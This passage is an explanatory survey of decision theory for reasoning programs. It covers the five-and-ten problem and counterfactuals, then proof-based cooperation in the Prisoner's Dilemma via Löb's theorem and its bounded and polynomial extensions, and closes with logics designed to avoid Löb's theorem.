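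Some methods can still be better than others despite the circularity, just as some memories are more reliable than others even though we have to rely on memory to check them. But the circularity does suggest that avoiding the five-and-ten problem doesn't show that a formal system is correct. Many systems avoid it, because it affects only those that use a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one.

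*Embedded Agency* accepts that there may be no uniquely correct counterfactuals, but argues that calling them subjective leaves the main question open. Intelligent agents do compare acts they don't perform, and often choose well, so a designer still has to decide how a program should make this comparison.

### Using Löb's theorem to cooperate

Defenders of proof-based reasoning can also point to cases where it works well. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate, and describes the logic of provability as "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". Consider a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If "both cooperate" is provable,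 each will find a proof and cooperate, so the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

This is the same kind of self-fulfilling proof that made the agent take $5, but here it leads to a good outcome. It also protects the programs from exploitation, since neither cooperates without a proof that the other will. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs with limited time to search for proofs. It argues that this matters in practice because software can easily share its code, and people can already give a theorem prover its own code and have it prove things about itself.

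These results now rest on a weaker assumption. The version of Löb's theorem for limited searches originally assumed that a formal system can check a proof with a second proof whose length grows only in proportion to the length of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the theorem still holds if the second proof's length grows as a polynomial in the first's, such as its square. It then proves that if a program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, two copies of that program will cooperate whenever their search limit is above some threshold.

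Other researchers have tried to avoid Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and presents two logics that avoid this. An agent using one of them might not find the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. But if it learned in some other way that it would take the $5, for instance by running a copy of its program, "if I take $10, I get nothing" would still be true as a material conditional. The agent would still need another way to work out what it would get by taking the $10.
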